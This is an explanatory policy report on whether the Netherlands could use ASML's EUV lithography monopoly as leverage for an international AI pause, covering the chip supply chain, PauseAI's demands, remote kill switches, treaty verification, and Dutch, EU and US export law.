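# Should the Netherlands use ASML's lithography monopoly as leverage for international AI governance?

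## What does ASML control, and what does PauseAI want done with it?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and chipmakers need these machines to produce the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips efficiently. The Dutch government decides which foreign buyers may have them and already refuses them to China on security grounds. Several campaigners and commentators now want the Netherlands or the European Union to use this power to slow down or govern the development of AI. One of them is PauseAI, a protest movement with Dutch origins that wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely.

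### From a lithography machine to an AI model

ASML sells to the companies that run fabs, the factories that make chips, and not normally to AI developers. For AI, the most important of these customers is TSMC in Taiwan. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the movement's page on how governments could enforce a pause, says TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of modern AI chips and names Samsung as the only other company able to make them. These fabs mostly make chips to order. Nvidia, which designs the best-known AI chips, owns no fab, so it sends its designs to TSMC and sells the finished chips.

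An AI processor also needs fast memory, and the three main makers of that memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, use EUV machines too. A packaging company joins the processor and memory, and cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of these chips in data centres. Developers train models there by running enormous amounts of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. PauseAI gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at about $10,000 each, or about $250 million in total.

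### What the machines do, and why ASML has no rival in EUV

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains that lithography works much like developing a photograph. The fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. The machine then projects light onto the wafer using a mask that carries the circuit pattern, which leaves the pattern in the coating. The fab repeats this dozens of times to complete the circuit.

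Finer patterns call for shorter wavelengths. DUV immersion machines, the older type, use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer that sharpens the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that. A fab can still print very fine features with a DUV immersion machine if it exposes one layer several times with different masks, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Costs go up, and the yield, the share of chips that work, goes down. PauseAI's page mentions the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which has made chips of the 7- and 5-nanometre generations this way, with low yields. (Smaller numbers stand for newer generations.)

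DUV immersion machines also matter to AI. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* lists AI accelerators built on older technology among the chips they make, along with controller chips for cars. TSMC made the A100 chips in PauseAI's GPT-4 example with a process that relied on DUV immersion machines. ASML's EUV monopoly covers the efficient production of the newest chips, but not every chip that can train a capable model.

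EUV light is difficult to make. VerWey writes that high-powered lasers hit 50,000 droplets of tin every second, each 30 millionths of a metre across, and the burning tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum, and it uses almost perfectly smooth mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. Trumpf, also German, supplies the high-power laser, and ASML's own division in San Diego, formerly Cymer, develops the light source. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 per cent of the machine itself. It mainly assembles some 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers into a device that weighs 180 tonnes, travels in 40 containers and cost a reported $350 million in 2023. VerWey calls the result "Dutch in name only", and no EUV machine can be built without certain companies in Germany and the United States.

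The same network of suppliers explains why nobody else sells EUV machines. Researchers in Japan and the United States began the work in the 1980s. When employees of AT&T Bell Laboratories took the idea to the US government in 1986, the reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print such small features on silicon. Intel invested $200 million in the technology in 1992, ASML shipped its first supposedly production-ready machines in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-made chips arrived only in 2019. A newcomer would have to repeat three decades of development and find its own optics and light source, because ASML owns Cymer and part of Zeiss's chip-optics business. It would also have to catch up while ASML keeps developing its technology, on which it spends €4.5 billion a year, according to AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that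 Intel already runs the next generation of EUV machine, High-NA, in volume manufacturing.

JPMorgan estimated that ASML had 94 per cent of the whole lithography market in 2025, a figure repeated by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026). In EUV its share is close to 100 per cent, and customers have booked its capacity into 2027. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders in April 2026 that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). PauseAI wants ASML to become one deliberately. The long queue makes that easier in one respect, because ASML could turn away a single buyer and sell the machine to the next in line at little cost. Turning away every buyer who rejects a set of conditions would be more costly, since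 a handful of chipmakers account for nearly all EUV orders.

### PauseAI's argument

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and now chairs its board, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*. It has grown into a network of national chapters that protest and lobby, but it has not yet persuaded any government to adopt a pause.

*Building the Pause Button* argues that a country that speeds up AI development keeps most of the economic and military gain, while the whole world shares the danger. Slowing down alone would put that country at a loss and remove little of the danger, so PauseAI concludes that no single country will pause and that only an international agreement can end the race.

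PauseAI looks to hardware as a way to enforce an agreement. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes a large training run hard to hide, at least for now. Very few companies can make the chips, so governments that control and monitor the supply chain could make sure that nobody starts a dangerous run. PauseAI reviews each stage of that chain, from silicon wafers to chip design, and calls ASML "a fundamental choke point", meaning that everyone depends on it and has no ready substitute. It adds that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built", because ASML's machines have remote kill-switches.

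The step from hardware to AI capability is the weakest in this argument, as PauseAI partly concedes. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and PauseAI cites several, such as a language model that outperformed its predecessor with an eighteenth of the parameters. It also accepts that the largest clusters of chips may already be powerful enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and lack only the software. If so, controlling new lithography machines would do nothing about those clusters. PauseAI proposes regulating dangerous software as well, as states already ban some kinds of information, but admits that software is much harder to control. Longterm Wiki reports a related objection from AI safety researchers, who argue that computing power alone may be a poor guide to what a model can do because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched Western competitors in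 January 2025 at a much lower training cost.

ASML is also less central to the plan than the phrase "choke point" suggests. The page ends with five steps for governments: designing chip firmware that can enforce a pause, obliging chip designers to use it, setting up a body that licenses the use of AI chips, mapping where the existing chips are, and investing in tamper-proof hardware. All five concern chips rather than lithography machines. PauseAI turned the general idea into a demand on ASML with a protest in Amsterdam.

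### The Amsterdam demands, followed down the chain

About 25 people took part in that protest, on 13 December 2025. PauseAI called on the Dutch government and ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. Because ASML supplies fabs rather than AI developers, the demand has to work through ASML's customers. PauseAI wants the government to require ASML to sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements, submit to verification by an independent regulatory commission, and require the same from their own business customers. PauseAI expects medical research, climate modelling and other useful AI to continue as before.

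Suppose TSMC orders an EUV machine on these terms. TSMC does not develop superintelligence itself, so it would promise not to make chips for anyone who does, and it would open its production and customer records to the commission. It would then ask Nvidia to accept the terms. Nvidia would have to promise not to sell chips for superintelligence projects, disclose its buyers, and ask them to accept the terms in turn. A cloud company that wanted Nvidia's chips would promise not to rent computing power to such projects, and it would ask its tenants to sign as well. The AI developer, last in the chain, would promise not to build a superintelligent system and would let inspectors examine its training runs.

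The obligation reaches AI developers only if "the same" includes the duty to pass the terms on. If the words cover only the commitment and the verification, the obligation stops at TSMC's direct customers, and a developer who buys from Nvidia isn't bound. PauseAI's purpose makes sense only on the wider reading, and a Dutch regulation would have to state the duty to pass the terms on explicitly.

Punishing a breach is harder than collecting signatures. If an AI developer at the end of the supply chain breaks the agreement, the Netherlands can withhold machines from TSMC, which may have done nothing wrong and makes chips for many other customers. For the pressure to reach the developer, TSMC must fear losing ASML's machines enough to threaten Nvidia, Nvidia must fear losing TSMC enough to threaten a cloud company, and the cloud company must be ready to drop the developer, a large customer.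 Each company would have to risk losing its best customers to enforce a foreign government's rule.

The terms would also apply to companies that have nothing to do with advanced AI. PauseAI's demand covers ASML's customers in general and does not distinguish between EUV and DUV immersion machines, so a maker of car chips would have to sign too. Such a firm would lose nothing by renouncing superintelligence, but verification might burden it considerably, depending on what the commission inspects. PauseAI's list of possible methods ranges from satellite images and customs data to visits inside fabs, data centres and AI companies. PauseAI describes inspections of developers as effective but highly invasive. Reporting devices built into the chips would intrude less, though users could defeat them by altering the firmware.

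### Three ways to use the monopoly

Proposals to use ASML's position differ in what the Netherlands or the EU would do and what must happen first. In a supply cut-off, the Netherlands or the EU would stop exports unilaterally, without a treaty, and hope that the shortage forces others to change course. Under conditional supply, exports would continue, but only to buyers who accept rules on AI and impose them on their customers. Treaty enforcement would require states to reach an agreement first. The members would then use machine exports to hold each other to a pause and to restrain countries outside the agreement.

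The Amsterdam demands call for conditional supply. *Building the Pause Button* is closer to treaty enforcement, since it calls for an international agreement and an institution to monitor and enforce it. The two positions are compatible if conditional supply is a first step. Longterm Wiki reports that PauseAI accepts national moratoriums as a fallback if international coordination proves impossible. Still, the theory that no country will pause alone is in some tension with a protest that asks one country to act alone. The best reply is that the Netherlands would be making a different sacrifice from the one the theory describes. It has no leading AI developer to hold back, so it would mainly lose ASML sales and anger its allies.

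David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a nonprofit on AI risk, also seems to want a treaty. According to AllMind's summary of *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, he urges governments to negotiate an international halt in 2026 and to end the production of advanced AI chips, with TSMC and ASML as the critical points.

A 2026 opinion article whose headline ends "Only Europe can make it stop" proposes an EU export ban on ASML's machines. According to the news aggregator AInauten, in *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, the article argues that a ban could force a pause. AInauten doubts this, saying a ban would hit European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. A ban is simpler than PauseAI's scheme because it needs no commission or chain of contracts. But unless the EU says what would end the ban, a chipmaker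 has no way to regain access to the machines through good conduct.

The threat of a cut-off can also serve goals very different from PauseAI's. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) argues that Europe should withhold ASML's machines from the United States until it gives Europeans access to its most advanced AI models, and should start talking to China if that fails. This would use the monopoly to expand access to powerful AI rather than to pause its development. A Dutch government that learned to use ASML as leverage might find this bargain more tempting than PauseAI's.

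Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten also favour conditional supply, but with different conditions. According to *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026), their 2026 article in the Dutch daily *De Volkskrant* would reserve ASML's most advanced machines for organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Musk announced the project earlier in 2026, partly to secure chips for Tesla, and that Fouquet expects its demand to resemble that of fabs producing millions of wafers a month. Musk has been courting ASML in person, and some of its employees objected on internal forums when he attended a company technology summit. *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte*,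 published by Wynia's Week, dismisses their objection on the ground that Musk can do more for ASML's success than the Dutch government can.

Terafab is a much easier case for conditional supply than TSMC because Musk would control both the buyer of the machines and a developer of AI models. A Dutch refusal to supply the machines would affect him directly, rather than through Nvidia or a cloud company. But the conditions themselves are harder to apply than PauseAI's. A moratorium on superintelligence is a single prohibition, though a difficult one to define, whereas "democratically controlled" and "sustainable" require an official to judge a whole company's conduct. Musk could also plausibly complain that the Dutch had written the criteria with him in mind.

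Paul van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, responded to Maheshwari and Barten in July 2026. He thinks their concerns are justified and agrees that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight. But he rejects their remedy: "Only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI."

PauseAI would probably accept that sentence. *Building the Pause Button* says nearly the same thing, that "the only way out is to have an international agreement". The paper's reply would be that such an agreement cannot be enforced without control over hardware. On that view, van Gerven's objection applies to a cut-off or a set of Dutch conditions offered as a substitute for a treaty, but not to treaty enforcement. The objection is harder to answer for the Amsterdam demands, which would have the Netherlands impose a moratorium on ASML's customers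 before any states have agreed on one. Those demands make sense as a route to an agreement only if losing new machines would hurt the United States and other AI powers enough, and soon enough, to make them negotiate.

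## Could withholding lithography machines enforce a pause on AI?

If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, fabs would still make chips with the machines they have, and AI developers could keep training models on the chips already in data centres. A halt would therefore remove the growth in chip production that chipmakers are planning. Its effect depends on how large that growth is, how soon AI developers would feel the loss, and what else they could use to make up for it.

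### How much a halt would take away

In July 2026, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that ASML knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had ever produced, 26 of which were no longer in service, leaving 314. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, a part of its annual report. At that rate, a one-year halt in sales would leave the world with 314 machines instead of 362, 13 per cent fewer.

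ASML is now growing too fast for 2025 to be a good guide. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fouquet expects to ship about 65 machines in 2026. He plans 30 per cent more capacity in 2027, hopes for another 30 per cent in 2028, and says even this won't satisfy customers. If ASML delivers 36 of this year's machines in the second half, the fleet will reach 350 by the end of the year. The table shows what would follow if exports stopped on 1 January 2027. It treats ASML's extra capacity as extra machines and assumes that no more machines are retired.

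| End of year | Planned fleet | Fleet after a halt | Shortfall | Extra output per machine needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 350 | 350 | none | none |
| 2027 | 435 | 350 | 20% | 24% |
| 2028 | 545 | 350 | 36% | 56% |

Counting machines understates the loss in one respect, because new machines are faster than old ones. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the current standard model exposes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model.

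Upgrades to existing machines would weaken the halt. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says they give customers "pretty fast incremental capacity" without a new building, and ASML upgraded a significant number of machines to the current model's standard in 2025. If an upgrade delivered the full 44 per cent difference between the two models, ASML could cancel out the first year of the halt by upgrading a little over half of the fleet. It probably couldn't upgrade that many, since many machines are already of the newest type. But a ban that covered only whole machines would still leave a large gap, so the Dutch government would have to stop upgrade parts and software as well.

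The loss would also take time to reach chip buyers. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Machines withheld in January 2027 would have made chips for sale in 2028. Until then, fabs would still be bringing the large deliveries of 2026 into production, so chip output would probably keep rising for about a year after the halt began.

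Even then, AI developers might not be the first to run short of chips. Fabs make AI chips and smartphone chips with some of the same processes, so TSMC could give AI chips a larger share of its frozen capacity. Nvidia can pay more for that capacity than most phone makers, so the shortage might reach phone buyers well before it reached OpenAI.

Withholding lithography machines would also not remove the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. These chips usually last a few years. As long as the fabs keep running, the stock will grow until chips wear out as fast as the fabs make them.

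A supply cut-off would thus slow the growth of computing power from about its second year, but it might have political effects much sooner. Fouquet says customers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028, and some already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. A Dutch announcement would disrupt those plans immediately. The case for using a cut-off to force negotiations rests mostly on that disruption, because the physical shortage would come too late to interrupt any training run now under way.

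### Maintenance and the "kill switch"

*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, a blog post in favour of using this power, concedes that existing machines would keep running "for a while" after an export ban. Its author doesn't know how much maintenance the machines need, but expects production to stop eventually. Production would stop only if the ban also covered spare parts and service.

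Fabs appear to depend heavily on ASML's service. The Economist reports that ASML's own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, can't be automated and that engineers have to learn them by experience. Evertiq's *ASML* says the machines would stop working without their technicians.

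None of the three says how long a machine would run without help. If machines began to fail within weeks, ending service would take effect far sooner than ending exports. If they lasted a year, fabs could use that time to train their own staff, strip some machines for parts and press the Dutch government to give in. A Dutch order would also have to bind ASML's staff in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose governments would want the fabs to stay open.

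A remote shutdown would be faster still. PauseAI says the pause button is partly "already built" because of this possibility. The evidence for it dates from May 2024, when Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* cited anonymous sources who said the two companies could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to TNW's (2024) account of the report, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do this, and that it could use the machines' maintenance software updates. ASML declined to comment. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* notes that nobody had disclosed in detail how the shutdown would work.

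ASML has since confirmed only that it can account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. It said this after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested in 2026 that an EUV machine might have reached China, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). Telemetry sends data from the machine to ASML, which doesn't show that ASML can shut the machine down remotely. ASML's control over the software makes a remote shutdown plausible, but the only evidence that one is ready is still an anonymous account of what ASML told officials.

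The reported plan is also meant for an invasion, when TSMC would want its machines disabled and could help. If The Hague imposed a pause, TSMC would want to keep them running and could refuse the next software update or disconnect them from the outside network. ASML would then have to fall back on withholding engineers and parts.

PauseAI's claim is therefore too strong. A working switch would stop the production of new AI chips within days, along with much of the world's supply of phone processors and advanced memory. AI training could still continue on the 20.2 million AI chips already sold. A government might want such a switch as a last resort against a rapid build-up of computing power, but it would have to act on data centres to pause AI.

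### Why conditional supply needs inspectors

An EUV machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask. The same machine can expose wafers for phone processors and AI processors, and the process does not depend on what the customer will do with the chips. ASML can check who bought a machine and where it is, but checking whether the buyer keeps a promise about AI requires looking further down the supply chain.

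The fab is a good place to start monitoring AI chips, because an inspector with access to TSMC's records could count those that leave the factory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that finished AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, because they have a large amount of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that chipmakers can see much of their customers' designs, and that independent engineers can take finished chips apart to check.

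The inspector still wouldn't know what the chips were for. The same Nvidia processor can analyse medical scans or train a more capable general model. Under PauseAI's conditions the first use is welcome but the second may be forbidden, so verification has to cover what the chips are doing in the data centre.

Parts of this would be easier for governments than for a private company. According to PauseAI's summary, Wasil and colleagues' 2024 paper on verifying international AI agreements describes inspections of chip factories as feasible, but says they need considerable resources and the host country's consent. The Netherlands cannot give that consent for Taiwan, but it could make access for inspectors a condition of sale, and TSMC might accept if it had no other way to get machines. Companies further down the supply chain, such as a cloud company in Texas with a customer in Singapore, have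 no contract with ASML, and a Dutch commission would have no legal right to enter their buildings.

### Machines, chips or data centres

Researchers on compute governance, the regulation of AI through its hardware, have long regarded the narrow supply chain as an advantage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. This argument supports some control over the supply chain, but it doesn't settle whether to apply that control to machines, chips or data centres.

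*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues for starting with access to chipmaking equipment and the monitoring of fabs, which it describes as "the most upstream enforcement point". It rates equipment restrictions as ready for use now because ASML's exports of EUV machines are already controlled. It compares lithography with the enrichment technology that nuclear non-proliferation rules restrict, but calls the parallel imperfect. One difference is that an enrichment plant makes a material with few civilian uses, while an advanced fab makes chips for almost everything.

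Koopmanschap and Barten's technical paper gives lithography a smaller role. Otto Barten also co-wrote the *De Volkskrant* article on conditional supply, so the paper is a useful check on that proposal. The paper divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Controls on chipmaking equipment belong to the second task, where they help track chips from the fab to the data centre. Of the eight proposed agreements the paper compares, only two include export controls on such equipment, while seven include on-site inspectors where the chips run.

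According to the paper, the second task should remain manageable. There are so few fabs, memory makers and packaging plants that governments could halt production if tracking failed, and nobody can at present build a secret fab for advanced AI chips. Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent, in an effort aimed at large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous model comes to need only a few hundred chips, finding them will be hopeless and nobody will need a secret fab to make them, so refusing to export lithography machines won't help.

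The most detailed plan for enforcing a treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants the development of superintelligence halted. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than several leading models of 2025 required. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work.

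Article VI of the draft, which covers production, is stricter about machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips if an international body tracked them. A sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. Sales of either to outsiders would normally be refused. The equipment rule is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a fab can make chips for many more, so a country could join the treaty, equip its fabs, then leave and keep making chips.

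The purpose of lithography controls in a long pause is therefore to limit how quickly a state that breaks away could build up computing power. But under the draft, the Netherlands would no longer decide which machines are exported. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block an ASML shipment. The draft leaves room for states with "specific leverage over AI development", and the Netherlands could demand a seat in return for its cooperation.

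Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore old chips even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also consider a more drastic plan, in which states would dismantle both the existing chips and the supply chain. A country that wanted to break out of the pause might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this plan because it would sacrifice the safe use of current AI, but control over ASML would matter most in this version of a pause.

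### Software moves faster than the fleet

All of these plans assume that a dangerous model will need a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the shortfalls in machines in the table above led to equal shortfalls in computing power, developers would make up for a 20 per cent shortfall with about two and a half months of software progress, and for the 36 per cent shortfall after two years with about five months.

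Progress may now be faster than that older trend implies. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks interviewing staff and studying internal data to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

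These figures describe one company, and the same method gives an acceleration of only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate measures progress from every source, including additional chips, so it can't simply replace the threefold yearly gain in the calculation above.

The delay in a supply cut-off looks worse at the pace METR estimates, because the year or more between a halt and the first missing chips would bring as much progress as two earlier years. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a shortage would slow that research too. This is the best argument for expecting a halt to have more effect than the table suggests. But a developer short of chips can move them from paying customers to research, and the shortage still wouldn't begin until 2028. The draft treaty deals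 with software by banning some AI research outright, but a supplier of lithography machines has no means to enforce that ban.

### There is no pause to enforce yet

Enforcing a treaty also requires having one, and the United States and China, which would have to lead it, have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns the use of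 AI in war and does not limit the training of more powerful models.

The two presidents publicly disagreed about broader rules. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain's Manchester Compact, which is meant to keep AI under human control, is still a proposal.

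The Netherlands could offer to use its export controls to help enforce a future treaty. If it acted now, it would have to write the terms itself and impose them against the declared policy of the United States. The US government also has considerable legal power over ASML's exports, so whether the Netherlands could act at all depends partly on the US, which it would be trying to persuade.

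## Why does the Netherlands restrict ASML's exports, and can it act without Washington?

Dutch restrictions on ASML have so far targeted China, and Casteels writes that the Netherlands has always imposed them under American pressure. In 2018, the Dutch government still granted ASML a licence to export an EUV machine to China. ASML needed the licence because EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

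*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) reports that American officials began lobbying against the licence the same year. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, agreed not to renew the licence when it expired on 30 June 2019. Casteels instead says the licence was withdrawn after Rutte visited the White House. Either way, ASML had not yet shipped an EUV machine to China, and it says it never has.

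Washington then turned to DUV immersion machines, arguing that Chinese fabs could make advanced chips with them by adding "booster technologies". Van der Lugt says these were mostly American etching tools, which remove unwanted material from a wafer after printing. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced that the most advanced DUV immersion machines would need a licence too. Four months later the United States restricted older DUV machines that The Hague had chosen not to control. To do so, it lowered the threshold in its de minimis rule to zero for these machines. The rule normally gives Washington authority over a foreign product only if at least 25 per cent of it is American technology.

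In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licence for two of those older models, so ASML applied to the Dutch government for them instead of the American one. The Netherlands extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The 2024 change returned the licensing decision for the two models to the Dutch government, but only after it had adopted the American restriction as its own.

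### Dutch reasons and American pressure

In a March 2023 letter to parliament, then trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher gave three aims for the export controls. The government wanted to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable uses, such as foreign military systems and weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted to avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter did not mention China or ASML.

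The military aim is plausible, but it doesn't explain the timing, because an EUV machine was just as useful to a foreign army in 2018, when the Dutch government licensed one for China. The aim of technological leadership fits the controls less well. Van der Lugt calls the older DUV machines ASML's "cash-cows" and argues that the company needs the income from them to pay for research. She also reports that the US government brought up its support for Ukraine in the talks on DUV machines, and that American makers of etching tools could keep selling to China after ASML lost its EUV licence. Washington also left those tools out of its October 2022 rules until Dutch companies complained.

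Van der Lugt wants the EU to resist American pressure, and her account argues for this. The order of events supports her claim that Washington took the initiative. It doesn't show that the Dutch reasons were a pretence, and by 2026 the cabinet was defending the existing controls as effective rather than trying to lift them. This history is a weak precedent for PauseAI's proposal. The Netherlands has shown that it will give up ASML sales for the sake of security, but it did so against China and at the request of the United States, its most powerful ally, whereas PauseAI is asking it to refuse machines to the American chip industry.

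### Who decides, and whether the law covers AI risk

Each EU member state decides on its own export licences under a common regulation on dual-use goods, adopted in 2021. In the Netherlands, the minister for foreign trade makes the decision. For goods on the common EU list, which include EUV machines, licensing authorities must consider international obligations, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the goods end up elsewhere (Article 15). For goods not on the list, a member state can introduce its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights (Article 9), as the Netherlands did for DUV immersion machines in 2023.

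Whether "public security" covers the danger from superintelligent AI is an open question, but the term is broad. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Germany's refusal to let the company Werner export a furnace to Libya. It held that a serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, can affect a member state's security. A government that believed superintelligence might kill large numbers of people could reasonably argue that this danger was a security matter too.

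Proportionality would be harder to show. ASML or one of its customers could go to court, and the minister would have to explain how refusing a machine to TSMC reduced the danger. A judge might ask why the state was withholding a machine that would mostly print chips for harmless purposes, while thousands of existing AI chips could still be used to train the models it feared. A treaty would make the minister's case much easier, because Article 15 requires licensing authorities to consider international obligations, among other things. Refusing a licence to enforce a treaty would therefore be easier to defend in court than refusing one to press the Amsterdam demands.

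PauseAI's plan depends on restricting buyers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but EU law treats them differently. As adopted in 2021, the regulation includes a general authorisation for exports of most listed goods to a few friendly countries, including the United States and Japan but not Taiwan or South Korea. ASML therefore needs Dutch permission to send an EUV machine to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, and the minister could refuse it or attach conditions. ASML can use the general authorisation to supply a fab in the United States, and the Netherlands can't take a country off an EU list by itself. DUV immersion machines are easier to restrict because the Dutch rule of 2023 was not limited to particular countries.

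An EUV restriction by the Netherlands alone could therefore have the perverse effect of moving chip production towards the United States, the country with the leading AI developers. It would block deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea, but Intel could still buy machines for its American fabs, as could Musk's Terafab if he builds it in the United States. TSMC, which already has a site in Arizona, would have a new reason to expand there. The US government might welcome this shift. To avoid it, the Dutch government would need the EU to change the general authorisation, which would give other member states a say.

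### The American rules and the MATCH Act

Washington can also control machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can require a license to export foreign-made products that rely on American technology or software. ASML could hardly ignore such a requirement, because it develops the EUV light source in San Diego, where American law applies directly.

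The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would make much greater use of this rule. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to impose those restrictions itself, according to a statement by the bill's Senate sponsors (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). According to Casteels, a single American component or piece of software would bring a machine under the rule. That would cover nearly everything ASML makes.

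The servicing ban may matter more than the sales ban. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. This is one of the few published estimates of how long fabs could run without ASML's servicing. It covers DUV machines, and EUV machines might fail sooner because they are more complicated. If the estimate roughly holds for other fabs, a Dutch service ban would take about as long to affect chip supplies as a halt in deliveries.

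Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to keep some discretion over enforcement even if the bill passes, and notes that President Trump has tried to maintain good relations with Xi. ASML would then depend on how each American administration chose to enforce the law, and a new administration could always enforce it strictly.

### An EUV machine in China?

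In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had suggested an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it had never shipped an EUV system, or a part made specifically for one, to China.

Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that nobody has published evidence for the claim. When Hoogeveen, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked the government about it, civil servants prepared a short briefing to accompany the draft answers. That briefing, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), describes the Bloomberg article as sharing "rumours" about EUV technology in China.

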